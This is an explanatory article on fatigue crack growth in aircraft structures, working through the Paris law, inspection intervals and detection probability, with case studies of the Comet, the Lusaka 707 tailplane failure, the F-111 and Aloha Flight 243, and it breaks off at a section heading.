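*N* is the number of cycles, so d*a*/d*N* is the distance each tip advances per cycle. Δ*K* is the difference between the highest and lowest *K* in a cycle. It equals *Y*Δσ√(π*a*), where Δσ is the difference between the highest and lowest stress. Nobody derived the law from the physics of slip, and engineers find its constants, *C* and *m*, by fitting it to crack measurements on a given material.

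Measurements from two loading arrangements strongly support using Δ*K*. When the load pulls on the ends of a plate, a crack in the middle grows faster as it gets longer. When the load pushes the faces of the crack apart from inside, *K* falls as the crack lengthens, and growth slows. AFGROW's *Application to Sub-critical Crack Growth* plots both sets of measurements against Δ*K*, and they fall on the same curve.

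The exact form of the law is harder to establish. In *A Critical Analysis of Crack Propagation Laws*, Paris and Erdogan showed that several mutually contradictory laws could fit the same small sample of data. They wanted any law tested against many specimens, across growth rates spanning several powers of ten. They offered their own formula only as a simple description of the broad trend.

The Paris law holds for the middle range of Δ*K*. As the highest *K* in a cycle approaches the toughness, cracks grow faster than the law predicts. Below a value of Δ*K* called the growth threshold, a long crack does not grow.

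According to Engineering Library's *Fatigue Crack Growth and Life Prediction*, the most popular explanation for the threshold is crack closure. A growing crack leaves stretched metal along its faces. This metal presses the faces together before the load reaches its minimum, so only part of each cycle acts on the tip. Grain boundaries may also block slip at the tip. Paris writes that closure makes the true threshold hard to define and that researchers still dispute it.

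Short cracks can grow at stress intensities below the threshold measured on long ones. A new crack has little stretched metal behind its tip to hold it shut, and no grain boundary blocks it while the tip is still inside one grain. If the threshold is 3 MPa√m, a plausible value for an aluminium alloy, then at a stress range of 100 MPa no crack with a half-length under about 0.3 mm should grow. But fatigue cracks start far smaller than that, within single grains, and some of them keep growing. A designer who treated the long-crack threshold as a safe limit would therefore miss this early growth.

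### A worked example

These figures are illustrative. A wide flat sheet has *Y* = 1, and the stress in it goes from zero to 100 MPa and back in every cycle. The material has *m* = 3 and *C* = 5 × 10⁻¹¹, with growth in metres per cycle and Δ*K* in MPa√m. Its toughness is 35 MPa√m, so the critical half-length is 39 mm, as before. The crack starts with a half-length *a*₀ of 1 mm.

The number of cycles comes from adding up 1/(d*a*/d*N*) over every small step in length. For *m* = 3 the sum is

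*N* = 2/(*C*(*Y*Δσ)³π^1.5) × (1/√*a*₀ − 1/√*a*c)

The first factor is about 7,180. With lengths in metres, the bracket is 31.6 − 5.1, or about 26.6. The crack therefore takes about 191,000 cycles to become critical.

| Half-length (mm) | Δ*K* (MPa√m) | Growth per cycle (thousandths of a mm) | Cycles so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 | 0.009 | 0 |
| 2 | 7.9 | 0.025 | 67,000 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 0.098 | 126,000 |
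| 10 | 17.7 | 0.28 | 155,000 |
| 20 | 25.1 | 0.79 | 176,000 |
| 39 | 35.0 | 2.1 | 191,000 |

The crack's half-length stays below 10 mm for 155,000 of its 191,000 cycles, or 81 per cent. It grows the remaining 29 mm in about 35,000 cycles. That figure overstates the time left, because a crack grows faster than the Paris law predicts when its stress intensity is close to the material's fracture toughness.

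Most of a crack's life passes while it is short, so its starting length affects its total life much more than its critical length does. If the crack starts at 0.5 mm instead of 1 mm, its life increases by half. Doubling the toughness makes the critical half-length four times as long but adds only 10 per cent to the life. However, the extra cycles all come at the end, when the crack is easiest to find. They extend the period after the crack reaches 10 mm from about 35,000 cycles to 54,000, so the main benefit of a tougher alloy is more warning rather than longer life.

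Published constants for 2024 alloy have exponents from about 2.9 to 4.2, so *m* = 3 is near the low end. Three sets of constants, assumed from their size to be in millimetre units, give lives of about 64,000, 161,000 and 186,000 cycles for the same crack and stress. The illustrative crack therefore grows somewhat slowly for this alloy, but not unrealistically. Batches of the same alloy also differ significantly in how fast they crack. With all three sets, at least about 80 per cent of the life passes before the crack reaches 10 mm, so that result depends little on the exact constants.

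### Crack growth in a Comet fuselage

The example leaves out the windows, frames and thousands of rivets in a real fuselage. The crack measurements that Withey used for the Elba aircraft came from a test of a real fuselage, that of the Comet G-ALYR. In *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows*, Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris (1962) describe submerging the fuselage in a water tank and raising it to its working pressure about once every 65 seconds, without applying wing loads.

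To watch cracks grow without destroying the aircraft, the engineers removed the paint around the window corners, inspected the corners often, and followed each crack through an inverted periscope. When a crack seemed about to spread rapidly, they stopped the test and repaired the window, so a single fuselage could provide measurements on many cracks.

G-ALYR went through 11,319 pressure cycles, including 747 flights in service. The first crack appeared at 5,248 cycles, at a corner of the third window on the left side. By the end, cracks had formed at sixteen corners of nine windows and two escape hatches. All of them started at countersunk rivet holes rather than at the edges of the openings, where the stress was highest. The stress at the outer row of rivets was perhaps half as high, but each hole might have tripled it locally, and fretting added to the damage.

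The aerial openings in the roof did not crack in the test. Atkinson and colleagues took off the reinforcing plates to examine the skin underneath. The Elba aircraft had broken at one of its own aerial openings after only 1,290 flights, so the result fits Withey's conclusion that the aircraft probably had a manufacturing defect there. The comparison is not exact, because a test with pressure alone is gentler than airline service.

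Most cracks were about a quarter of an inch (6 mm) long when the engineers first saw them, and grew by roughly an inch in the next 500 cycles. Their later growth depended on how the skin was fastened to the nearest frame. In the centre section, where rivets joined skin and frame, several cracks became critical at about 3 inches, just before they reached the frame. One of them jumped 2 inches in a single cycle. The frames then slowed these cracks, and a crack that entered a rivet hole could stop for a time, in one case for more than 1,800 cycles. The cracks became critical again beyond the frame, at about 6.5 inches.

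The frames gave less protection elsewhere. Towards the tail, where the skin was bolted only to the stringers at each frame, a crack crossed the frame without slowing. When it reached 7.1 inches, it grew to about 12 ft in one cycle. At an escape hatch next to a partial frame, a 2.75-inch crack caused a catastrophic failure. A single critical length for the whole aircraft would therefore have been misleading.

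The engineers intended to stop every crack before it spread rapidly, but they failed to stop four in time. They had either misjudged how fast a crack was growing or been unable to watch more than two at once.

### How little warning there was

By the time a crack was a quarter of an inch long, about 90 per cent of its total life, counted from the aircraft's first flight, had passed, though the proportion varied. At the third window on the left, the engineers first saw the crack at 5,248 cycles and had to repair the window at 6,042, so 87 per cent of the crack's life had passed when they found it. They found a crack at the window in front of it after only 74 per cent of its life, partly because it was just a tenth of an inch long and partly because a rivet hole later delayed its growth for almost 900 cycles.

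If the 90 per cent figure applied to the two Comets lost in 1954, a quarter-inch crack would have existed for only about the last 130 flights of G-ALYP and the last 90 of G-ALYY. It would also have been harder for an airline inspector to find than for the engineers at the tank, who knew where to look and had stripped the paint. Atkinson and colleagues doubted that anyone would have found the cracks so early in normal service. They suggested partly pressurising the cabin during inspections to pull the cracks open.

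Cracks in G-ALYU, the aircraft from the 1954 tank test, grew about four times as fast as those in G-ALYR, and its cabin first failed after about half as many cycles. The main difference between the tests was that G-ALYU's included wing loads, which pass into the fuselage and strain the skin around the windows. G-ALYU had also made about 480 more real flights. With only two aircraft and one measured window crack in G-ALYU, nobody can say how much of the difference in results was scatter, and Atkinson and colleagues call their data too meagre for reliable analysis. Their explanation, the wing loads, is still the most likely one. If it is right, a test with pressure alone overestimates the cabin's life and how much warning a crack gives before the cabin fails.

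The Comet cracks also grew far faster than the one in the worked example. An inch in 500 cycles is about 0.05 mm per cycle, well over 100 times the example's rate at a half-length of 10 mm. The average hoop stress in the Comet's window panels was close to the example's 100 MPa, but the stress around the window corners was two to three times as high as elsewhere. With *m* = 3, the higher stress alone makes growth 8 to 27 times faster. Bulging of the curved skin and the acceleration of growth as stress intensity nears the material's toughness probably explain much of the rest. High local stress therefore shortened the warning from tens of thousands of cycles to hundreds.

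### Three kinds of unseen damage

When inspectors report no damage, the structure may have none, it may have damage too small for their method to detect, or it may have detectable damage somewhere they didn't look. These three situations carry different risks and call for different action, though people often treat them as one.

Apparently no crack had formed at G-ALYR's aerial openings, so there was no damage there. This conclusion is well supported because the openings were examined closely under the plates. A glance at the outside of the plates would have been much weaker evidence.

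Whether damage can be detected depends on the inspection method as well as on the crack. In the worked example, an inspector who can find only cracks with a half-length of 10 mm or more will find nothing for 155,000 cycles, however carefully he looks. A method that can detect cracks with a half-length of 2 mm shortens that period to 67,000 cycles and increases the warning from about 35,000 cycles to 124,000. Detection also depends on access, as with the probable defect under a bolt head in the Elba aircraft.

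One crack in G-ALYR was 3.4 inches long and had already reached a frame when the engineers found it, even though they were inspecting the fuselage often and expected cracks at the window corners. At the growth rates they measured elsewhere, it had probably been longer than a quarter of an inch for several hundred cycles. In airline service before 1954, few people had any reason to search for such cracks, and damage that nobody looks for can become large.

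Better instruments can find smaller cracks, but only in places that someone examines. Inspections also need to be frequent, because a crack can grow from undetectable to critical between two of them. At the fourth window on G-ALYR's left side, a crack caused catastrophic failure 725 cycles after it was first seen. A Comet made about 1,000 flights a year, so an annual inspection could have missed it.

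## From fail-safe to damage-tolerant design

The Comet's cabin had little capacity to withstand a crack once it began to run. Fail-safe design provides that capacity by sharing a load among several members, so that the others carry it if one breaks, or by adding straps and frames that stop a running crack in the skin. From 1956, US civil rules let a manufacturer show either that a part had a safe life or that it was fail-safe. A fail-safe structure had to be unlikely to fail catastrophically after the fatigue failure or "obvious partial failure of a single principal structural element".

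Fail-safe design has saved many aircraft. In September 1970 an Aer Lingus Boeing 707 flying out of London suddenly lost cabin pressure when a frame and about 1 metre of skin gave way at its cargo door, but the rest of the fuselage held. *Threats to Aircraft Structural Safety*, by the US Air Force structural engineers Tiffany, Gallagher and Babish (2010), describes about 40 cases in which fail-safe design prevented a disaster. Most appear to be cracks in the lower wing skins of one aircraft type, the KC-135 tanker. The longest of these cracks reached about 1.1 metres, according to *Effect of Aircraft Failures on USAF Structural Requirements* (Lincoln, 2000).

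The British accident inspector Wilkinson (1979), in *Aircraft Accident Report No. 9/78*, points out that a structure with one spare member stops being fail-safe as soon as the main member breaks. The remaining structure has its own safe life, usually a short one, because the surviving members carry more than their normal load. Somebody therefore has to find the first broken member before the second fails. US and British regulators recommended inspections for this purpose, but their general rules did not require them.

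The outer wings of the US Air Force's F-4 fighter folded on a hinge held by several metal lugs. Ground crews folded the wings before flight to see whether a broken lug dropped out, and they had caught 34 this way. On 23 January 1973, at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, a lug broke in flight. The next lug already had a small fatigue crack. The outer wing came off and hit the tail, and the aircraft broke up. Lincoln writes that this accident convinced the Air Force that no structure is fail-safe without an inspection programme designed to find the broken member in time.

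### The Lusaka accident

On 14 May 1977 a Boeing 707 freighter of the British airline Dan-Air was approaching Lusaka, Zambia, in good weather when the right half of its tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the tail, came off. The aircraft pitched nose down and hit the ground about five seconds later, killing all six people aboard. The aircraft had made 16,723 landings.

An airliner's tailplane normally pushes the tail down to balance the aircraft, which puts its upper side in tension. In the 707, a beam called the rear spar carried most of this load. In early models, the spar had strong lengthwise members, called chords, at its top and bottom, with a thin metal sheet called the web between them. Boeing simulated a failure of the top chord by fitting a pin at its root and breaking the pin under load. The front spar carried the load safely. In a separate fatigue test, the same tailplane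 went through about 240,000 simulated flights before its top chord cracked.

The later 707-300 had a larger tailplane, so Boeing added a third chord halfway up the rear spar as a reserve. The chord carried almost no load in normal flight, so fatigue would not weaken it before it was needed. Test flights then showed that the new tailplane twisted too easily, and Boeing replaced part of its aluminium top skin with stainless steel. The stiffer steel took a larger share of the load and passed it to the spar through the fasteners. The change made the tailplane stronger under a single load but shortened its fatigue life, which nobody realised at the time.

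Boeing never ran a fatigue test on the redesigned tailplane. Neither US nor British rules required one for a structure the manufacturer had declared fail-safe. The company relied on calculations and the earlier tests, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepted this. The FAA's case study of the accident, *Boeing 707-300*, now lists the assumption that the two designs would behave alike as a flaw in the certification.

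The crack began at the eleventh fastener hole in the top chord, 36 cm out from the root. It took about 7,200 flights to sever the chord, and for much of that time it grew by a millimetre every 125 flights. It once jumped 21 mm inside the metal in a single flight but barely lengthened on the surface. Part of the damage came from a load that the original fatigue analysis had left out. When the pilots raised the speed brakes after landing, the tailplane shook about five times a second, with loads of up to 80 per cent of the highest in a typical flight.

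Boeing had calculated that if the top chord broke, the middle chord, the lower web and the bottom chord would carry the load. But the stub of the top chord on the fuselage side of the break was still very stiff, so load passed down into the middle chord and then back up through the web into the stub. This pulled at the edge of the middle chord across the grain of the metal, the direction in which it was weakest, and tore it.

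After the accident, Boeing cut the top chord of a retired tailplane and loaded it in stages to reproduce the failure. The spar broke at a load about a third higher than that of a steady landing approach. Pulling the nose up during an approach could have exceeded that load by 20 to 25 per cent. Wilkinson estimates that the Dan-Air aircraft probably flew up to 100 times with a severed top chord.

### Why the inspections missed the crack

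The inspection meant to find such damage was part of the C check, a routine overhaul that Boeing recommended every 1,800 flying hours, or about every 630 flights for this aircraft. An inspector examined the outside of the tailplane by eye. Boeing's planning document allowed 24 minutes for each side, including time to check a few other items.

This check could find a chord that had broken completely and gaped open. After the accident, inspectors found that they could see partial cracks in other 707s if they knew exactly where to look, but that in practice a visual search would miss them, even with a dye that seeps into cracks. The C check could therefore have prevented the accident only if it had fallen within the last 100 flights or so before the crash. With one check every 630 flights, the chance of that was at most 16 per cent. The aircraft's last C check was 176 flights before the crash,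 when the chord was probably still in one piece.

Dan-Air's schedule called for a more thorough inspection, with the access panels open, on only a quarter of the fleet every 14,000 hours. Even then, inspectors could not see the front of the spar up close.

Wilkinson considered the C check adequate for the structure that Boeing believed it had built. If the reserve chord had worked as intended, the aircraft could have flown safely until the next check. This is a fair defence of the people who wrote the inspection schedule, but the schedule's safety depended on a calculation that nobody had tested. The crack grew across the exposed top surface of the chord over about 3,500 flights. With a method that could detect it at the start of that period, inspectors would have had at least five chances to find it at the normal C-check interval.

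The FAA responded with airworthiness directives, which are legally binding orders to inspect, repair or ground aircraft. The first, issued four days after the accident, required a visual inspection. Nine days later, a second required inspection with either dye or an eddy-current instrument, which induces small currents in the metal and detects how a crack disturbs them. Later directives required inspections every 375 flights and then the installation of a fourth chord. Of the 521 aircraft flying with this tailplane, 38 had cracks in the rear spar.

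### The F-111 and the assumed flaw

Some structures have no second member to take the load if the first fails. Each wing of the F-111, an American fighter-bomber, swung backwards and forwards in flight on a pivot fitting of high-strength steel. On 22 December 1969, an F-111 that had flown for only about 100 hours lost its left wing as the pilot pulled up from a practice attack at Nellis.

The Air Force had based the F-111's safe life on a fatigue test of 16,000 simulated hours. A scatter factor of four would normally give a safe life of 4,000 hours, but the test loads were heavier than those expected in service, so the Air Force credited the aircraft with 6,000. A factor of four was probably too low for high-strength steel. Lincoln gives a factor of about 3.5 for aluminium with fairly consistent fatigue lives, but says that high-strength steel may need a factor as high as 13. Even a factor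 of 13 would have given a safe life of more than 1,200 hours, about twelve times as long as this aircraft lasted.

The wing broke at a crack that had formed while the fitting cooled after its final forging. Engineers can't rely on a scatter factor to cover a part that left the factory cracked, because the test specimen may have no such crack.

The Air Force could not reproduce the failure in a laboratory and never saw another F-111 fail this way in flight, but other aircraft had similar histories. One F-5 passed 16,000 hours of testing, while another broke after 1,900 hours in service because of a tool mark in the wing. A study of 12 Air Force fleets in the late 1960s found that more than 56 per cent of fatigue cracks had started at manufacturing or material defects.

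To return the F-111 to service, the Air Force cooled each aircraft to −40 °C and loaded it to the highest load it was designed to meet in service. Cold makes steel less tough, and critical crack length is proportional to the square of toughness. If toughness falls by a fifth, the critical length falls by 36 per cent. An aircraft that survives the test therefore has no crack as long as the reduced critical length in the parts the test loads heavily. Engineers can then calculate how many flying hours it would take a crack just short of that length to become critical at normal temperatures.

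The Comet's pressure tests at 1⅓P also ruled out cracks above a certain length, but engineers then had no established way to calculate how many flights an aircraft could safely make after passing. For the F-111, engineers calculated how long a test result remained valid, and the Air Force repeated the tests, at first after about 1,500 flying hours. By 2000, 11 aircraft had suffered major failures during these tests. Lincoln concludes that each would have broken in service before reaching the life that fatigue testing had supposedly established.

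The Air Force then changed its design rules to require damage tolerance, an approach in which engineers assume that cracks exist and schedule inspections to find them before they become critical. Its specification MIL-A-83444, dated 2 July 1974, required engineers to assume that every critical part contained a flaw from its first day in service. At a fastener hole, the standard flaw was a corner crack 0.05 inches (1.27 mm) long, which represented burrs, scratches, badly drilled holes and other unpredictable defects. Away from holes, engineers assumed a surface flaw, typically 0.125 inches deep.

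Engineers also use the assumed flaw to schedule the first inspection, commonly by half the time the flaw would take to grow to failure. If the assumed flaw is the 1 mm crack in the earlier worked example, it becomes critical after about 191,000 cycles, so the first inspection is due by about 95,500 cycles. For new designs, the Air Force asked that the flaw take two full service lives to become critical.

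The assumed flaw size is a judgement about how badly flawed a part could leave the factory. Some parts, such as the titanium castings of the F-22 fighter, need a larger one. Tiffany and colleagues, who say engineers have repeatedly pressed for a smaller standard flaw, defend the original size by citing 35 years of success. They report that the Air Force lost 37 aircraft to structural failure between 1972 and 2008, and that fatigue caused 44 per cent of those losses, or about 16. They don't give a matching total for the years before 1972, but fatigue destroyed four B-47s in March and April 1958 alone. The improvement looks real, although better stress analysis and fatigue testing probably account for some of it.

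### The civil rule of 1978

Civil regulators were slower to change. In April 1976 an Avro 748 lost a wing over Argentina, and all 34 people aboard died. Its designers had intended the wing to be fail-safe, but the cracks formed at rivet holes under reinforcing plates, where nobody could see them. The Lusaka accident followed a year later. In September 1978 the FAA amended rule 25.571, which covers fatigue in large airliners, effective 1 December. Manufacturers of new aircraft types now had to calculate how cracks would grow and use the results to set inspections.

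The amendment applied to new designs, but thousands of older airliners were already in service. Their manufacturers reassessed the structures to work out where a crack would be dangerous and how fast it would grow. They listed the extra inspections in Supplemental Structural Inspection Documents, which airlines added to their maintenance programmes.

The rule lets a manufacturer keep a part on safe life if damage tolerance is impractical for it, and landing gear is the usual example. Its steel carries very high stress, so even a tiny crack can be critical. For an illustrative stress of 1,000 MPa and toughness of 60 MPa√m, the critical half-length in a flat plate is only about 1.1 mm. Inspectors would have to find much smaller cracks than that on a part covered in paint and grease, and repeat the inspection at short intervals. Corrosion can also extend cracks in such steel under a steady load,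 which makes their growth harder to predict. Replacing the parts at a fixed age is more practical for an airline.

Tiffany and colleagues argue that the drafters of the 1978 amendment meant to add damage tolerance to fail-safe design but accidentally left out the explicit fail-safe requirement. Inspections for slow crack growth don't protect an aircraft when an engine bursts or a large bird hits the tail, but a second load path may. An FAA advisory group tried to restore the requirement in 1999, but then objected to the wording that a joint US and European working group proposed, and the attempt failed.

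Tiffany worked with that group, so this is one side's account of the dispute, but the argument is sound. In the Aer Lingus case, nobody had found the damage before the skin opened, and the surrounding structure saved the aircraft. The FAA instead concludes from Lusaka that fail-safe design can't be trusted unless engineers understand how the structure fatigues. The two positions are compatible, and an aircraft with both a second load path and inspections based on crack growth is safer than one with either alone.

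### Setting an inspection interval

To set an inspection interval, engineers first need to know how small a crack inspectors can find. They give inspectors a set of specimens, some with cracks of known length, without telling them which are cracked. The fraction of cracks found at each length gives a probability-of-detection curve.

Suppose an inspector has an even chance of finding a crack with a half-length of 5 mm, and each doubling of length multiplies the odds of detection by nine. The chance of detection is then 90 per cent at 10 mm and almost 99 per cent at 20 mm, but only 10 per cent at 2.5 mm. The inspector will sometimes find a crack that short, but an inspection schedule should not depend on finding one.

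The Air Force uses the crack length at which the chance of detection is 90 per cent, and requires 95 per cent confidence in that figure because an inspector can do well in a test by luck. An inspector whose true detection rate was 90 per cent would find 29 cracks out of 29 only 4.7 per cent of the time (0.9²⁹ = 0.047), so finding all 29 is just enough to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true rate is at least 90 per cent. Finding 10 out of 10 is much weaker evidence, because the same inspector would do that about a third of the time.

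The next step is to calculate how many cycles remain between the detectable length and the critical length. In the earlier worked example, the stress range is 100 MPa and the critical half-length is 39 mm. A crack detectable at a half-length of 10 mm leaves about 35,500 cycles. An inspection every 35,500 cycles would give the inspector only one chance to find it, possibly just before the sheet broke. Engineers therefore divide by a safety factor, often two or three. With a factor of three, the interval is about 11,800 cycles:

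inspection interval = cycles from detectable to critical length ÷ safety factor

This schedule no longer works if the stress doubles. Critical length is inversely proportional to the square of the stress, so the critical half-length falls from 39 mm to about 9.7 mm. The sheet now breaks before the crack reaches the 10 mm that the inspector can reliably find, so more frequent inspections with the same method would help very little.

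| Stress range (MPa) | Critical half-length (mm) | Detectable half-length (mm) | Cycles left | Interval for three chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39 | 10 | 35,500 | 11,800 |
| 100 | 39 | 2 | 124,000 | 41,400 |
| 200 | 9.7 | 10 | none | none |
| 200 | 9.7 | 2 | 11,000 | 3,600 |

A more sensitive inspection method restores some warning time at the higher stress, but only if the airline also inspects more often. With an exponent of 3 in the growth law, doubling the stress makes a crack of a given length grow eight times as fast. If the airline bought a better instrument but kept inspecting every 11,800 cycles, a crack could still grow from 2 mm to its critical length between two inspections.

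Engineers therefore have to know the stress in service, but the stress can change, or their estimate of it can be wrong from the start. The Air Force lost a T-38 trainer after its training command changed how it flew the aircraft without telling the maintenance engineers, who left the inspection intervals unchanged.

In November 2007 an F-15C fighter broke in two behind the cockpit. A lengthwise member with no backup was as thin as 0.039 inches in places where the drawings required at least 0.09. The loads in the original fatigue test had also been milder than those in actual use by a factor of ten or more, and neither that test nor earlier analysis had revealed the high stress at this spot. Tiffany and colleagues argue that if engineers had used the correct stress, the damage-tolerance method would have scheduled at least two inspections there before the accident. This supports the method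 but also shows that it protects only the places engineers have identified as critical.

### Repeated inspections and shared causes of misses

If an inspector has a 90 per cent chance of finding a crack, he misses it one time in ten. When misses are independent, the chance of missing it *n* times in a row is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

where *p* is the chance of finding it in one inspection. With *p* = 0.9, two inspections miss it one time in a hundred and three miss it one time in a thousand.

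This calculation is cautious in one respect, because the crack grows between inspections and becomes easier to find. In the example at 100 MPa, a crack with a half-length of 10 mm at one inspection reaches about 14 mm by the next and 22 mm by the one after. On the detection curve above, the chance of missing it all three times is about 3 in 100,000.

But misses are often not independent. Suppose that 5 per cent of cracks lie under a plate where the instrument can't detect them at all, and that the inspector finds enough of the others to bring his overall success rate to 90 per cent. He then misses about 5.3 per cent of the cracks he can reach. If *h* is the hidden fraction and *m* is the chance of missing a crack within reach, the chance that *n* inspections all fail is

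*h* + (1 − *h*)*m*ⁿ

The chance of missing a crack in all three inspections is just over 5 per cent, about fifty times the one in a thousand that the simple formula gives. Ten inspections would hardly reduce it further, because almost all the remaining misses are cracks under the plate. A trial on specimens without such plates would not reveal this problem and would overstate how reliably the inspector finds cracks.

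The inspections in the accidents described above had this weakness. Every C check on the Dan-Air 707 relied on someone looking at the outside of the tailplane, so a partial crack missed at one check was likely to be missed at the next. On the Avro 748, the plates hid the rivet holes at every visual inspection.

Using several inspection methods helps, but they can all miss the same flaw. The F-111's pivot fitting went through three kinds of inspection at the factory, and all three missed its crack. Magnetic particle inspection, in which iron particles gather at a crack in magnetised steel, failed because the fitting was so large and oddly shaped that the magnetic field was too weak to draw the particles to the crack. Ultrasound could not detect a crack lying at that angle to the surface. X-rays probably missed it because of the same angle and because the crack was so tightly closed. If each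 method independently caught 90 per cent of flaws, all three would miss only one flaw in a thousand, but the chance is higher when one feature of a flaw, such as its angle, can hide it from more than one method.

The cold proof test avoided this problem because nobody had to detect the crack. A long enough crack in a heavily loaded part would break the part, whatever the crack's angle. Most airliner structure can't go through such a test routinely, so airlines have to look for hidden cracks, for instance by removing a plate or a fastener, or by scanning from another direction.

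Inspectors can be a shared cause of misses. Tiffany and colleagues worry that inspectors who find nothing in the same places year after year become complacent. If they do, their chance of missing a crack rises at every inspection, and scheduling more inspections could make the problem worse.

The risk also depends on how many parts in a fleet develop cracks. The assumed flaw is one that only a rare bad part would have, and Lincoln notes that an inspector is much more likely to miss a significant crack than a part is to start life with a larger flaw. If one critical part in 10,000 develops a dangerous crack, and inspections miss one such crack in 1,000, one part in 10 million remains dangerous. If nearly every part develops one, as can happen when a fleet grows old, the same inspections leave about one part in 1,000 dangerous. Lincoln therefore advises recalculating the risk as a fleet approaches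 general cracking, and shortening inspection intervals if necessary.

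## Multiple-site damage and Aloha Airlines Flight 243

Neighbouring rivet holes in a fuselage joint have the same shape, carry nearly the same stress and go through the same number of flights, so in an old aircraft many of them can crack at about the same time. Engineers use the term multiple-site damage for many small cracks in the same structural element, such as a skin panel or a joint. Similar cracks in adjacent elements, such as a series of frames, are multiple-element damage.

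Either can lead to widespread fatigue damage, which the FAA's *Aging Airplane Program* (2010) defines as cracking at many places that has reduced residual strength below the required level. A joint with a dozen tiny cracks has multiple-site damage, but this becomes widespread fatigue damage only when the joint can no longer carry every required load.

### Why many short cracks can be worse than one long one

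Take a wide flat sheet of aluminium alloy under a stress of 100 MPa, with a row of 5 mm holes whose centres are 25 mm apart. The row runs across the direction of the pull, as a lengthwise fuselage joint runs across the hoop stress. Suppose every hole has a crack of the same length on each side. Each 25 mm of sheet then has to pass its load through the strip of sound metal between two facing crack tips:

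average stress in the strip = 100 MPa × 25 mm ÷ width of the strip

When each crack is 6.2 mm long, the strip is 7.7 mm wide and the average stress in it reaches 325 MPa, the yield strength Johnson lists for 2024-T351. Each hole and its two cracks then measure about 17 mm from tip to tip. In the earlier example, a lone crack in a sheet under the same stress had to reach 78 mm before it spread rapidly.

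*A Laboratory Study of Multiple Site Damage in Fuselage Lap Splices* (Mayville and Sigelmann, 1993) rates multiple-site damage on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that every hole has cracks of equal size and the metal between them is about to yield. A joint from a Boeing 727 scored 0.28.

Uneven cracks can join suddenly. Suppose the cracks are 5 mm long, so the strips between them are 10 mm wide and under 250 MPa of stress. One strip breaks, perhaps because of a scratch. If its two neighbours share its load equally, their stress rises to 375 MPa, which is above the yield strength but below the alloy's breaking stress of about 450 MPa. They may hold for a while, but less than a millimetre of further growth in each crack is enough to break them too. The next two strips would then be under at least 625 MPa, so they would break at once and the failure would spread along the joint. This calculation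 ignores the much higher stress at the crack tips, so a real joint would probably fail sooner.

Multiple-site damage also shortens the warning. An inspector who can reliably find only cracks with a half-length of at least 10 mm has about 35,500 cycles to find a single crack. If every hole is cracked, the metal between the holes yields when the half-length, measured from the centre of the hole, is about 8.7 mm, which is before the inspector can reliably find the cracks.

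A more sensitive inspection method helps less with a row of cracked holes than with a lone crack. Mayville and Sigelmann note that engineers often give 0.1 inches (2.5 mm) as the shortest crack that regular inspections find reliably. For a 5 mm hole, that is a half-length of 5 mm. With the growth constants from the earlier example, a lone crack would take about 65,000 cycles to grow from that length to critical, but a fully cracked row would yield after only about 24,000. Neighbouring cracks also speed up each other's growth, so 24,000 is an overestimate.

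Small cracks can also defeat the parts meant to stop a running crack. A frame or strap across the crack's path takes some of the load and lowers the stress at the crack tip, but it can hold the crack only if the skin beyond it is sound. If that skin already has small cracks, the running crack can join them and continue.

US Air Force engineers understood this well before the Aloha accident. According to the National Research Council's *Aging of U.S. Air Force Aircraft* (1997), the C-5 transport's wings could lose one of their long planks without breaking, but a 1972 review warned that this would no longer be true once the adjacent planks contained many small cracks.

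### How the roof came off

On 28 April 1988, about 18 ft of upper fuselage tore away from Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 carrying 95 people from Hilo to Honolulu, just after it had levelled off at 24,000 ft. The rush of air swept a flight attendant out of the cabin to her death. Seven passengers and another flight attendant suffered serious injuries. The captain landed on Maui. The aircraft had made 89,680 flights in 35,496 flying hours, according to the FAA's *Aloha Airlines Flight 243, N73711*.

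The fuselage failed along a lap joint on its left side, at stringer S-10L, where the upper skin panel overlapped the lower one by about three inches. On the first 291 aircraft of the 737 type, Boeing relied on adhesive to carry the hoop load from one panel to the other. Three rows of rivets also fastened the panels together, but Boeing did not intend them to carry that load.

The adhesive came in a woven cloth and cured at room temperature, so factory workers had to keep it as cold as dry ice until just before they used it. Sometimes it cured too early, moisture condensed in the joint, or workers prepared the metal surfaces poorly. Weak bonds therefore appeared at random, and some areas never bonded. In service, moisture got into the gaps and corroded the metal, which made more of the bond fail.

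Where the adhesive had failed, the rivets carried the load. The skin was only about 0.9 mm thick, so the countersunk holes for the flush rivets had knife edges like those at the Comet's aerial openings. The upper skin carries its full load at the top row of rivets, because none of that load has passed to the lower skin. Cracks formed at many neighbouring holes along that row.

Mayville and Sigelmann reproduced this kind of joint in flat panels 12 inches wide and ran more than 120 tests. Nearly every design with flush rivets developed multiple-site damage. They also tested Boeing's repair, which replaces the flush rivets in the top row with button-headed ones in larger holes. The repair made the joint last at least four to five times as long.

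The knife edge explains only part of that gain. The repair worked about as well when the researchers deliberately left cracks extending beyond the enlarged holes. Doubling the sheet thickness from 0.040 to 0.080 inches, which also removes the knife edge, less than doubled the life. The panels may have lasted about twice as long as real fuselage joints, so the tests are better for comparing designs than for predicting when an aircraft will crack.

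The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US aviation accidents, concluded that numerous cracks along S-10L had linked up quickly. The piece of fuselage that could have confirmed this was lost in the Pacific. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1989), investigators inferred the sequence from the rest of the aircraft, damage on Aloha's other 737s, growth rates measured from striations, and the joint's service history. A passenger later reported that she had seen a lengthwise crack in the top row of rivets as she boarded but had not told the crew.

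### Flights, hours and years

Aloha's aircraft made unusually short trips between islands. The accident aircraft's flights averaged 24 minutes, but each counted as a full flight cycle for the cabin.

Aloha Airlines allowed one and a half times as many flights between D checks, the heaviest routine inspection, as Boeing had planned. Boeing recommended a D check every 20,000 flying hours, and Aloha's interval was 15,000 hours, but the airline accumulated flights at about twice the rate Boeing had assumed. The accident aircraft averaged about 2.5 flights per hour, so 15,000 hours came to about 38,000 flights. At half that rate, Boeing's 20,000 hours would have been about 25,000 flights. Aloha would have needed an interval of 10,000 hours to match Boeing's plan.

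Corrosion depends on calendar time, and Aloha took eight years to complete a D check, the top of the six-to-eight-year range Boeing had assumed. The NTSB considered eight years too long to catch failed adhesive and corrosion early, so counting flights correctly would not have solved the whole problem.

Aloha also divided the D check into 52 packages and did parts of it overnight. It usually had no spare aircraft, so inspectors and mechanics knew that the plane they were working on had to fly the next morning. Because they examined only a limited area at a time, they never assessed the condition of the whole structure.

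### The assumption that a crack would be obvious

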